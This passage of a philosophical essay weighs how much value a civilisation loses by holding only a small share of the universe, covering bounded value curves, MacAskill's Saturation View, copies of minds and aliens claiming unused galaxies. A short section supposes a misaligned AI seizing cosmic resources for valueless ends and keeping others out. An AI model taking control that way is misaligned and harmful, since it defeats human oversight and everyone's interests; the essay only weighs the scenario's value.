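To see why, start with a guaranteed payoff. If timidity is false, some larger payoff always makes up for a slightly lower probability, so we can keep swapping one gamble for a better one until the probability of winning is as close to zero as we like. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff, which is recklessness. Anyone who ranks gambles by their average value is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't.

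These labels describe how a theory behaves when payoffs can be as large as one likes, and they are a poor guide to gambles within the affectable universe. The logarithm is reckless because it has no ceiling. Yet with resources counted in stars, it makes one galaxy worth 52 per cent as much as the whole affectable universe, so under it a civilisation with one galaxy should refuse any lottery that offers less than a 52 per cent chance of the whole. The bounded curve whose scale is the whole affectable universe is timid, but under it a civilisation with one star should swap that star for a one in 10²¹ chance of everything. So only a low ceiling, or a curve that bends early, protects common-sense utopia from long shots.

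One can also object to tiny probabilities without thinking that further lives add less value. Beckstead and Thomas discuss *tail discounting*, which ignores a gamble's most extreme outcomes, up to some small probability at each end, except to break ties. This rules out the one in 10²¹ lottery. But it also implies that a chance of 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of a single life just above it. And it doesn't address gambles at ordinary odds, such as a one-in-ten chance of eleven solar systems.

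### What a ceiling costs

If value has a ceiling, a tiny harm can outweigh an enormous gain even at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the further years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away, so the first bet is better.

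They also argue that timid theories have trouble with payoffs that were already unlikely. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. That seems an obvious improvement. A second redesign saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and nobody when it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. A timid theory can imply that the last machine is no better than the first, in which case at least one of the redesigns wasn't an improvement.

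Even with a ceiling on value, a long shot can still be the better choice. Imagine a utopia whose historians record an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a terrible one. If the records are true, the world is already close to the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If they are forged, there is plenty of room for improvement. So it could be better to help a handful of people only if the records are forged than to help everybody only if they are true.

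Recklessness is no easier to accept. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. A ticket is therefore better than any prize it can give, and whatever you won, you would want to trade it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has some version of this problem unless it violates the even more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

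Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless agents would become obsessed with infinity. A civilisation that was nearly certain it could never create infinite value would still put its resources into looking for a way, instead of building a finite utopia. They don't say which of these options we should accept.

### Does it matter how the ancient Egyptians lived?

The main objection to diminishing value is that it makes the worth of a new life depend on people whom that life will never affect. Suppose you could create a hermit who has a decent life and never meets anyone. In the worked example, where ten billion people have an average wellbeing of 100, adding a hermit with a wellbeing of 30 makes the world worse, because he falls below the threshold of 42. Now suppose historians discover that the ancient Egyptians were so numerous and miserable that the average is really 50. The threshold drops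 to 21, and adding the same hermit makes the world better. It seems absurd that you would need to know about ancient Egypt to decide whether to create him.

Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, raised this kind of objection against Hurka and, according to Sider, claimed that it refutes every compromise between the total and average views. Sider's geometrism is a counterexample to that claim, since it always counts creating the hermit as an improvement. But Sider conceded that a variant of the objection still applies. If you create two hermits, one better off than the other, any ancient Egyptians whose wellbeing lies between theirs put the worse-off hermit lower in the ordering, so how much his happiness counts compared with the other hermit's still depends on ancient Egypt.

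A bounded curve applied to total wellbeing does better than either. If everyone beyond our influence contributes a total of *b*, the curve 1 − e^(−r/k) multiplies the value of whatever we add by e^(−b/k). This factor is the same for all our options, so it doesn't change how they rank, even when they are gambles. The same holds when *b* is uncertain, provided it is independent of how our options turn out. Only straight lines and exponential curves have this property. With a logarithmic curve, learning of vast happy populations elsewhere should make us more willing to take risks with our own.

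Beckstead and Thomas describe a case that is a problem even for the exponential curve. Suppose that *n* people might exist in a galaxy we can't affect. One option creates a trillion times *n* lives here, but only if those distant people exist. The other creates just *n* lives, in different circumstances that are a trillion times less likely. On every timid theory, there is some case like this in which the first option is no better than the second, even though it would create far more lives and is far more likely to do so. On the exponential curve, this happens once the distant people's wellbeing exceeds about 28 curvature scales, because any lives we add then have less than a trillionth of the value they would have if the distant people didn't exist.

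The best reply is that distant facts do matter, and that this is not always strange. A ranger guarding forty rhinos would reasonably relax a little on learning of a thriving herd in the next valley, even though the two herds will never meet. Some of what makes an outcome good may likewise depend on the whole, such as whether a species survives or how varied its cultures are. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a modest dependence on things our choices don't affect might be acceptable, but they are troubled by how dramatic it becomes.

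But the reply fits goods of that kind better than it fits happiness. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. It is hard to believe that this could have only trivial value because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. These people's happiness is no less good for *them* if others are happy elsewhere. Someone who cares mainly about how good happiness is for the people who have it has little reason to think that further lives add less.

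### Where would the ceiling be?

Even people who accept a ceiling on value disagree about how high it is. At the Existential Choices symposium, held online in 2025, one participant asked why it should matter that value is concave, since it could level off and still allow futures many orders of magnitude better than the present if the ceiling is high enough. MacAskill agreed in principle, but he thought people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuition, which would put it very low on a cosmic scale. He suggested that a common-sense utopia within the solar system would already take us more than halfway to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise expect a ceiling that matches our ethical intuitions to be low.

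A ceiling that low also conflicts with common sense. If one star is worth half of everything on the exponential curve, ten stars are worth 99.9 per cent of it. A civilisation with ten stars should therefore refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction even to gain the rest of the 20 billion galaxies. A power curve that gives one star the same value (a = 0.014) has no ceiling and flattens more slowly. On that curve, the ten-star civilisation should accept a risk of up to 48 per cent, and one per cent of the universe is worth 94 per cent of the whole.

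MacAskill mentioned another reason to think that value has an upper bound. The most natural way to extend the axioms of expected-utility theory to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St Petersburg gamble, requires value to be bounded. But this argument doesn't show where the bound is, and if it were very high, small shares would be worth very little. The belief that small shares are nearly as good as the whole therefore rests on the common-sense intuitions.

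Beckstead and Thomas note that it is hard to comprehend ever larger payoffs, so our intuitions about them may be unreliable. They cite experiments by Baron and Greene in which people's untutored judgements about large numbers were very poor. Intuitions about tiny probabilities may also be influenced by real life, where anyone offering a one in 10²¹ chance of paradise is probably lying or mistaken. The difficulty of comprehending large numbers also casts doubt on intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion, since nobody can picture 100 trillion lives.

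Intuitions about smaller gambles are less open to these doubts, but they don't settle how much value further lives add at the scale of galaxies. Suppose someone judges that a certain common-sense utopia is at least as good as a 10 per cent chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. On the exponential curve, this judgement implies a curvature scale of at most 12 stars, so one per cent of the universe is worth practically as much as all of it. On a power curve, it implies only that *a* is at most 0.77. If *a* is 0.77, one per cent of the universe is worth 2.9 per cent of the whole.

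## Do copies and near-copies add less value?

According to the replication argument, a second galaxy is worth as much as the first because a civilisation can repeat there whatever it did in the first. With digital minds, it could repeat itself exactly by running copies of the most efficient mind it can find, all living the same life, around every star it owns. Many people who would not discount the happiness of a stranger in a remote galaxy feel that the trillionth copy of the same life adds less value than the first. If they are right, value could level off because a civilisation runs out of new kinds of good life, even if it still has room for more people.

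### Two brains in the same state

A perfect copy of a mind may not add any experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagined two brains in the same conscious state, identical down to the last atom. He called the view that there are two experiences *Duplication*, and the view that there is only one, supported by both brains, *Unification*. If Unification is right, a galaxy full of copies of one mind contains a single experience, and even a total utilitarian would see no added value in a second galaxy unless it contained new experiences.

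Bostrom argued for Duplication. If Unification were true, someone who copied a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and it is hard to believe that an exact copy far away could make torture any less wrong. He also thought the universe was quite likely infinite, in which case random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it would already exist.

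His other argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will misread it as 3.1 K, but we can trust our own reading because such observers are rare. On Unification, there would be exactly one of each distinct experience, so mistaken experiences wouldn't be rare compared with correct ones.

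These arguments make Unification hard to accept, but they don't quite settle what copies are worth, because a second experience can exist without adding as much value as the first. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, tested this with a gamble. Suppose you live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in perfect step on separate computers. The operators are short of money. They can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a bet with a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

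On average, each option saves one copy, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Dai preferred the sure copy and guessed that most people would too. That implies one copy is worth more than a hundredth of what a hundred copies are worth. But Dai's chooser lives inside the simulation and has a personal interest in at least one copy carrying on. An outsider with nothing at stake might find the two options much closer in value.

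### Variety and Homogeneity

A rule that discounted only exact copies would be easy to get round by changing the colour of one object in the background of each life. *The Saturation View* (April 2026), a first draft MacAskill wrote for the research organisation Forethought, proposes a theory on which near-copies also lose value. He developed the theory with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

The draft begins with two worlds. In *Variety*, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives. They differ enormously in physical form, personality, interests and accomplishments, and some are slightly better off than others. In *Homogeneity*, there are just as many individuals, but all are replicas of the best-off individual in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

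Almost every standard view in population ethics instead ranks Homogeneity above Variety, and the proof takes two steps. The first step raises everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person, leaving their lives otherwise unchanged. This is an improvement by the *Pareto* principle, that a world is better if some are better off and nobody is worse off. The new world has the same number of people at the same level as Homogeneity, so the second step applies *Anonymity*, the principle that worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of wellbeing. The new world is therefore exactly as good as Homogeneity, which makes Homogeneity better than Variety. Total, average and egalitarian views all agree, because they depend only on levels of wellbeing and not on how alike the lives are.

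MacAskill's main argument for resisting this conclusion starts with a single life. He expects that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time, would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over reliving their best moment for ever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. If the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, as many utilitarians believe, then variety across lives should matter too.

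The argument relies heavily on the guarantee about boredom, which may be impossible to imagine properly. Paolo Lammens, commenting on the forum version of MacAskill's (2026) *The Saturation View*, argued that people picture themselves being bored in Homogeneity and so count the harm of monotony twice, since the stated levels of wellbeing already include it. A commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses* found that he no longer had the intuition when he imagined being unable to remember his past experiences. He would then choose an amazing experience over a slightly lesser one every time.

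The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill accepts this in his reply to critics, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (May 2026). He says the value of variety belongs to the pattern of lives in the world. He also says that anyone who rules out such values must deny that art, knowledge or nature has any value beyond its effect on wellbeing. This fairly describes what the view commits one to, and anyone who values happiness only for the sake of the people who have it will reject the view.

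### From experiences to a total

The Saturation View turns the preference for Variety into a formula. Its basic units are things that can have a level of wellbeing, and MacAskill leans towards using experiences rather than whole lives. Each unit belongs to a *type*, which depends on qualities such as its emotional tone, complexity and what it is about, but not on how good it is.

The types make up a landscape, with a distance between any two of them that is small when they are alike. An experience adds *intensity* at its own type and, more weakly, at types within a limited reach. If experience *i* has positive wellbeing *uᵢ* and type *tᵢ*, the intensity at a point *s* is

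I(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ))

Here *d* is the distance, *R* is the reach (which may be greater for better experiences), and κ falls from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach. Intensities add, so two identical experiences produce twice the intensity of one.

The diminishing returns come from the next step, in which a *saturation function* φ converts intensity into value. The Forethought draft does not commit to one formula for φ. It requires only that φ start at 0, always rise, be concave, and approach 1 without limit on how much intensity there is. The value of all the good experiences in a world is then

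V = ∫ C(s) × φ(I(s)) dμ(s)

where *C(s)* is the most value available at *s*, and μ measures the size of each part of the landscape. A similar integral for bad experiences is subtracted by default. The total of all the maximums is finite, so the value of the world has a ceiling.

MacAskill's toy version has a three-by-three grid of types, each worth at most 1, and uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1). The central cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in any other cell spreads its intensity over that cell and its neighbours. A type in the middle of an edge reaches six cells, so a world containing only copies of it is worth at most 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

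In the full theory, the reach of each type is tiny, and there may be trillions of trillions of types. MacAskill also wants φ to be nearly straight until there are very many similar experiences. One function he suggests, *x*/(1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*) with *k* = 10, departs from a straight line by only one part in 10,000 halfway to its maximum. So the second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and the theory ranks small or varied populations almost as total utilitarianism does.

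### What one per cent could cover

To apply this to shares of the universe, suppose there are *T* equally valuable types, too different to affect one another, and a civilisation spreads *N* equally good lives evenly over them. The bounded curve from the earlier comparison, with *T* lives as its curvature scale, gives a total value of

T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

The formula also has a natural meaning for someone who thinks copies are worthless. If *N* lives fall at random among a large number of types, the formula gives the expected number of types with at least one life.

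What a one per cent share is worth depends on how many lives per type the whole affectable universe could hold.

| Lives per type in the whole universe | Value of a 1% share |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% |

If the whole universe could hold only 0.01 lives per type, even the largest civilisation would never have to repeat a type, and each new galaxy would add as much value as the last. If it could hold 1,000 per type, a civilisation confined to one per cent of the universe could have ten lives of every type. The exact shape of the curve matters less than the number of lives per type. A one per cent share reaches 90 per cent of the value at about 890 lives per type on the x/(x + 1) curve, and at about 94 on the curve that stays nearly straight.

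This model discounts copies more heavily than MacAskill does, since the second life of each type adds only 37 per cent as much value as the first. If returns to a type fall that far only after *m* lives, one should compare *N* with *T* × *m*, a rough measure of the landscape's capacity.

Nobody knows that capacity, even roughly. The Forethought draft mentions trillions of trillions of types, and considers the possibility that one type would need trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway to its maximum. Together these figures imply a capacity of about 10⁶⁰. The computing figures in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* imply that the stars of the affectable universe could run about 2×10⁴⁶ human-like minds at once, or 2×10⁵³ hundred-year lives in a billion years. If the units are lives, that would use only a tiny fraction of the capacity, so one per cent of the universe would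 be worth one per cent of the whole. But if the units are one-second experiences, the same minds would have 6×10⁶² of them, over 400 times the capacity, and one per cent of the universe would be worth nearly 99 per cent of the whole.

MacAskill offered those numbers as illustrations, and a different unit would require different numbers of types and replicas. Still, choosing lives or moments as the unit can move the answer from one extreme to the other.

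There could also be far more types. The commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses* suggested that the number of morally distinct experiences might be 2 to the power of the number of neurons. For a human brain, that number has about 26 billion digits, and no civilisation could produce more than a tiny fraction of that many experiences. But most of the possible experiences would presumably be indistinguishable for any purpose anyone cares about, which is why the Saturation View groups near-duplicates together.

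On MacAskill's view, our considered judgements about value can determine types and distances, and so how coarse the grouping should be. Types and distances needn't refer to anything independent of ethics and can simply describe which variety is worth having. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it limits what we can learn from the theory about shares, because someone already convinced that a single galaxy is nearly enough can use a coarse landscape, while someone who thinks a galaxy is a tiny beginning can use a fine one.

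The theory has more definite implications for how a civilisation should use its share. MacAskill notes that a joyful and diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were of human-inspired kinds. Suppose the universe can hold 1,000 lives for every possible type. A civilisation that fills the whole universe with a tenth of the types gets 10 per cent of the possible value, while one that uses one per cent of the universe but includes every type gets nearly all of it. If the universe can hold only 0.01 lives per type, the large civilisation gets 96 per cent and the small one gets one per cent.

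### Suffering that repeats earlier suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view comes from bad experiences. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, more of a kind that is already common enough hardly matters. On the exponential curve, once the amount of one type of torture reaches twenty times the scale on which its badness levels off, the next victim's torture adds only two billionths as much badness as the first victim's. Adding a huge amount of such suffering along with one barely good life of a new kind could then be better than adding nothing. The draft calls this the problem of *cheap suffering*.

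Tobias Häberli argued in the forum discussion of MacAskill's draft that torture is just as bad for the victim even if someone else has already gone through something similar. Bostrom's argument about copying a brain in pain also applies here, because it was about the wrongness of torture as well as the number of experiences.

The Forethought draft replies that every view that limits badness and ranks gambles by their average value has a similar problem. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. Someone offers to create one barely good life if it is empty, and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. If badness has a limit and the full universe would be close enough to it, accepting the offer is better than refusing it. MacAskill would reduce the problem by making the limit so astronomically large that the problem arises only with astronomical numbers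 of near-copies. The reply shows that other views share the problem, but it gives little reason to think that the trillionth victim matters less.

One could let the value of happiness level off while suffering adds up without limit. MacAskill is reluctant to do this because it brings back fanaticism. A tiny probability of a sufficiently vast amount of suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. This asymmetry could also make a small civilisation better than a large one. In the model with 1,000 lives per type, going from one per cent of the universe to all of it adds 990 lives to each type but almost no value. Suffering would outweigh that gain if the average extra life contained enough of it to cancel one part in 22 million of the value of a life of a wholly new type.

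In his May replies, MacAskill suggests a third arrangement, with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. This addresses the objection that varied tortures are no worse than the same torture repeated. But if the badness of suffering still levels off as suffering accumulates, this arrangement broadens the problem of new suffering counting for too little, because past suffering of any kind would make every new kind less bad.

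### What distant aliens have already done

The Saturation View also has the problem that the value of a new life depends on how many similar lives exist elsewhere, including those of ancient Egyptians and of aliens we could never detect. Häberli found it strange that facts we probably can't know could radically change how much our actions matter.

MacAskill accepts this dependence on what else exists, since valuing variety requires it. He argues in the Forethought draft that the dependence is much milder than on other views that reject separability. When two populations affect entirely different parts of the landscape, their values add. Aliens whose experiences are nothing like ours therefore make no difference to our choices, and neither do the ancient Egyptians unless we plan to create lives like theirs. If trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks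 it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

This works well for decisions on the scale of a planet, but it helps less with shares of the universe. If one per cent of the affectable universe is enough for us to nearly fill the landscape, then a distant alien civilisation of the same size, with minds similar to ours, could nearly fill it too. That would leave little value for us to add, whether we used one per cent of the affectable universe or all of it.

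An infinite universe is the extreme case, because it might already contain every type of experience infinitely many times. MacAskill allows that this may be the world we live in, and that on the simplest version of his view nothing we do could then make it any better. He leans towards a version that uses *hyperreal numbers*, which include quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Another happy life in a full region would then add an infinitesimal amount of value. (Whether a cosmos that is merely very large would make such a view proportional again is a separate matter.)

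### If everyone already exists somewhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, had already drawn a practical lesson from this possibility in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* (2008). He argued that we probably live in a *Big World*, one that is large compared with the number of different things it could contain. He cited the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that, if space is infinite, an exact duplicate of you should exist within about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres. The many branches of quantum mechanics would also provide duplicates, and Yudkowsky considered those branches the best reason to believe in a Big World.

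If every possible person exists somewhere, deciding not to create someone here affects only where her copies live and how well, not whether she exists. Yudkowsky concluded that we should care less about creating lots of people and more about the welfare of those already alive in our region. It might be better to have fewer people with better lives, because the others will be born elsewhere, mostly into places with a higher standard of living.

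Yudkowsky gave an example in which 999 of every 1,000 babies are born in happy regions and one is born in an unhappy region. The happy regions could create ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. About 99.99 per cent of babies would then be sort of happy, instead of 99.9 per cent being really happy. He thought this would be a mistake, at least on the face of it, though he said it depended on how unhappy the unhappy regions were. Similarly, he didn't want more copies of himself, but he wanted as many as possible of those that exist to be having a good time.

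Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if all that matters is that each possible life exists, and every possible life does exist, then improving lives here is as pointless as creating them, because the improved versions already exist too. Yudkowsky answers that we can't change whether a happy version of someone exists, but perhaps we can change what fraction of her versions are happy. Another commenter replied that caring about proportions would favour rare and exotic beings over the people around us, since it takes far fewer new copies to change the proportions for a being that hardly exists anywhere.

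Yudkowsky said he was badly confused about how to count copies and didn't want his argument to rest on the details. That leaves him with the more modest claim that in a Big World we needn't worry as much about creating diversity ourselves, because we can rely on other people to exist elsewhere. If so, anyone who wanted the whole affectable universe mainly to bring every kind of person into existence would have much less reason to want more than a small share. The claim wouldn't give a total utilitarian who accepts Duplication any reason to settle for less.

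## Does it matter what happens to the rest of the universe?

A civilisation that settles one per cent of the affectable universe does not settle the other 19.8 billion galaxies. In the comparisons so far, those galaxies had a value of zero, as if they would stay barren. They might, but somebody else might also use them, well or badly, and they might contain a great deal of suffering.

### If the rest stays empty

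If the rest of the universe stays empty, 99 per cent of the possible value is lost on the linear view, but very little is lost if returns diminish early enough. Both results assume that an untouched galaxy has no value in itself, which not everyone accepts. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might keep most of the accessible cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. If untouched galaxies have value of their own, settling one destroys some of that value, so a small share could be best even if returns don't diminish and the trillionth happy life adds as much as the first.

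A region without people might also contain things that matter. According to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, we might discover, with more moral or empirical insight, that the universe is already full of beings or things we care about. If some of them are suffering and a large civilisation could help, then a civilisation that stops at one per cent leaves most of that suffering in place. This is speculative, but we are only assuming that the rest of the universe is empty.

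The rest of the universe also probably wouldn't stay empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if the law lets whoever arrives first keep what they find, control of space will go to those most willing and able to grab it. A civilisation that stops expanding should expect others, from Earth or elsewhere, to continue.

### If others use it

Suppose our share is *s*, others use a fraction *u* of what we leave, and they get *q* times as much value from each galaxy as we would have got. On the linear view, the total, as a fraction of what we could achieve with everything, is

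s + (1 − s) × u × q

With a one per cent share, the total value is 0.01 if nobody else does anything worthwhile, and 1 if others use all of the rest as well as we would. A total utilitarian therefore needs to estimate *u* and *q* to say how much value is lost if we get only a small share.

*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates *u*. The post argues that if humanity never created a spacefaring civilisation, alien civilisations would claim about 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. That best guess comes from simulations Cook published in 2022, and a more conservative model by Finnveden gives 64 per cent.

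These figures are averages over possible worlds, weighted by how much our choices matter in each, so they are not simply the chance that there are aliens nearby. The weights depend on one's decision theory. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an act causes. On that theory our choices matter most in worlds where we are alone, because our descendants would get the most there. With that weighting, the post finds that others would recover only a minority of what we leave. *Evidential decision theory* also counts what an act is evidence for, including what exact copies of us are doing elsewhere. Up to about one civilisation per reachable region, worlds with more civilisations contain more copies of us, so they get more weight. The 84 per cent figure depends on this weighting, so someone who rejects evidential reasoning has no reason to accept it.

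According to the post, Earth may stay habitable for another one to two billion years, long enough for another intelligent species to evolve and settle space if we don't, but resources would decay in the meantime. The estimate is for a humanity that never leaves home, so applying it to a civilisation that stops at one per cent assumes that it doesn't keep newcomers out.

If the 84 per cent figure is right and aliens use galaxies as well as we would, a one per cent share leaves the universe with 84 per cent of the possible value, even on the linear view. This makes the choice between gambles less important but hardly changes which one is better, because the aliens would also move in if humanity died out. Extinction now scores 0.84 instead of 0, a sure one per cent scores 0.8416, and the whole scores 1. The small share is still only a hundredth of the way from extinction to the whole, so a total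 utilitarian should still swap it for any chance of the whole above one in a hundred.

If the universe is as crowded with civilisations as these estimates assume, we may be unable to get all of it anyway. In Finnveden's model, as the post reports it, a civilisation from Earth would get only about 5 per cent of the region it could reach. Other civilisations would get 64 per cent of that share if we never existed.

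The value of *q* is even less certain. The post considers, as a separate hypothesis, that alien civilisations would create about as much value as ours. It starts from the principle that we should expect to be typical. But we have observed no alien civilisations, and even if we evolved in a typical way, they might not share our values.

### Other humans and misaligned AI

The other users might also come from Earth. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform* (2024), Neyman asked people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend) whether a world with an aligned AI would be better by their own values than one with a misaligned AI. One commenter guessed that a future controlled by other humans would have about two-thirds of the value of one the commenter controlled, and seemed to think that a future controlled by a misaligned AI would have about a ninth. Both guesses leave aside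 any gains from trade, and the commenter called them "incredibly unconfident".

These are one person's guesses, but they show how much depends on who the other users are. Suppose we hold one per cent and others use all of the rest. On the linear view, the total is 67 per cent of the possible value if the others are humans of the kind the commenter imagined, and 12 per cent if they are a misaligned AI. Unlike aliens, these users would not exist if a catastrophe had wiped out humanity and its machines, so extinction could score 0. A total utilitarian who accepted the commenter's guess about humans should then refuse a lottery between the whole universe and extinction if the chance of winning were less than 67 per cent.

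The guess about humans rests partly on expecting people to reflect carefully before using resources on a cosmic scale. The commenter thought more than half of the computing power humans control across the galaxies would go to whatever such reflection recommended, since people who don't reflect probably won't want to use so much. Neyman has since argued that most of the future's value lies in worlds where it goes extremely well, and comparatively little in those that are good but not great. He put the chance of the future going extremely well at 20 per cent if AI doesn't take over. On that view, decent but unambitious people who controlled the rest of the universe might recover very little of its potential value.

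It also matters whether those who use the resources keep others out. *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth* considers the case in which aliens would do as much good with our resources as we would. In that case, an AI that used everything it could reach for something valueless, and kept the aliens away, would be much worse than a catastrophe that only wiped us out. Similarly, if we had 1 per cent of the resources and the other 99 per cent was valueless and defended, the total value would be 0.01, whereas it might be 0.84 if the 99 per cent was undefended. The commenter in the thread likewise thought misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, because of the potential for aliens, but considerably better than nobody ever making much use of the galaxies.

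Another commenter asked why a universe controlled by misaligned AI should have positive value at all. They guessed that its value was negative on average, partly because they gave some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering. The first commenter replied that most of what such an AI made would probably have about zero value, and that any suffering it caused by accident would be far less intense than the most intense happiness possible with the same computing power. Neither had much evidence, but if the average value is negative, *q* is below zero and leaving more of the universe to others makes things worse.

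### Goods and bads, added up separately or together

On the linear view, a galaxy's worth of bad lives cancels a galaxy's worth of good ones wherever they are. Bounded views need a further rule, because one can apply the curve before or after subtracting the bad from the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two procedures:

- *Separate aggregation* adds up all the goods and applies the bounded function to them, does the same for the bads, and then combines the results. With *g* units of goods and *b* of bads, the value is v(g) + v(−b).
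- *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the function once, to what is left. The value is v(g − b).

They compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads. Suppose x units of goods have value v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2), and x units of bads have value −v(x).

| Future | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 9 | 0.993 − 0.393 = 0.600 | v(9) = 0.989 |
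| 5 goods, no bads | 5 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

The larger, flawed future is better under joint aggregation, but the smaller, flawless one is better under separate aggregation. The first five goods bring the curve close to its ceiling, so the next five add only 0.075, while the single bad falls on the steep part of its own curve and subtracts 0.393. If the curvature scale were above about 4.2 units instead of 2, the larger future would be better under both procedures, though its value would still be higher under joint aggregation than under separate aggregation.

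Now suppose that common-sense utopia, which fills one star system, is halfway to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread over all 10²² stars (their count) in which one star system's worth of resources, or one part in 10²², goes to bads. If goods and bads are symmetrical, those bads take the universe halfway to the limit on badness, and the total falls from 1 to a half. On the exponential curve, two systems' worth of bads reduce it to a quarter and ten to a thousandth. Keeping bads below even one system's worth is demanding, since the same share of global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

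A higher ceiling makes this problem less extreme but doesn't remove it. On the bounded curve v(x) = 1 − 10^(−100x), where *x* is the fraction of the universe's resources in use, one per cent of the universe is worth 90 per cent of the whole, and each further hundredth closes nine tenths of the remaining gap to the ceiling. On separate aggregation, a civilisation that fills the universe loses half of its value if 0.3 per cent of its resources go to bads. If one per cent do, its value is only 0.10. A civilisation that holds one per cent of the universe and also devotes one per cent of its resources to bads scores 0.87, nearly nine times as much, because it contains a hundredth as much suffering.

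The smaller civilisation is better, even though the larger one has the same proportion of good lives. How much better depends on what counts as a bad. If only lives not worth living count, a universe of happy people with ordinary headaches contains no bads. If each bad experience counts separately, the headaches alone could cancel most of that universe's value.

The balance shifts further towards bads if they weigh more than goods, or if their badness has no limit. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. In the earlier case, where one star system is halfway to the ceiling, suppose badness grows linearly from the same starting slope as goodness. About 1.4 star systems' worth of bads would then cancel out a universe full of flourishing lives. If bads had five times the weight, 0.29 of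 a star system's worth would be enough.

One could avoid this by putting a low limit on badness, but on separate aggregation, further suffering would then again count for too little. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a limit just as implausible on joint aggregation, because in a world already close to it, it could be worth taking a fifty-fifty gamble between adding any amount of suffering and adding enough happiness to make up for the existing suffering.

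### Scale-tipping

Joint aggregation seems better suited to a defender of small shares, because happiness in the rest of the universe can make up for suffering there. But it has a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale-tipping*. Suppose that *N* goods balance one bad, and that common-sense utopia by itself would be at least half as good as the best feasible future. If the universe contains a million galaxies of bads and *N* million galaxies of goods, they cancel exactly, and the universe is as good as an extinct one. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star then makes the universe at least half as good as the best feasible future, although a million galaxies are still full of suffering.

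On the linear view, a single star can also turn a bad universe into a good one, but it changes the total by only a minute fraction. On joint aggregation with a low ceiling, it changes the total by half the distance to the best possible future. A defender could reply that the million galaxies of suffering have been fully made up for, so adding a utopia to them is like adding it to an empty universe. That reply is consistent, but it requires treating a universe with a million galaxies of misery as morally equivalent to an empty one, which is what makes the case disturbing.

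A higher ceiling again makes the problem less severe. On the curve where one per cent of the affectable universe is worth 90 per cent as much as all of it, getting halfway to the ceiling takes a surplus of 60 million galaxies rather than one star. That is still only 0.3 per cent of the affectable universe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think joint aggregation is the only kind of bounded view on which a flawed future easily counts as mostly great, and they don't find it very plausible. Such a view may also favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, or only a very distant one. In one example they give, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, so a one in 10,000 chance of the worst would outweigh a near-certainty of the best. They add that extinction might not be better if aliens were likely to settle our region and even more likely than us to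 make it terrible.

### What the rest has to be like

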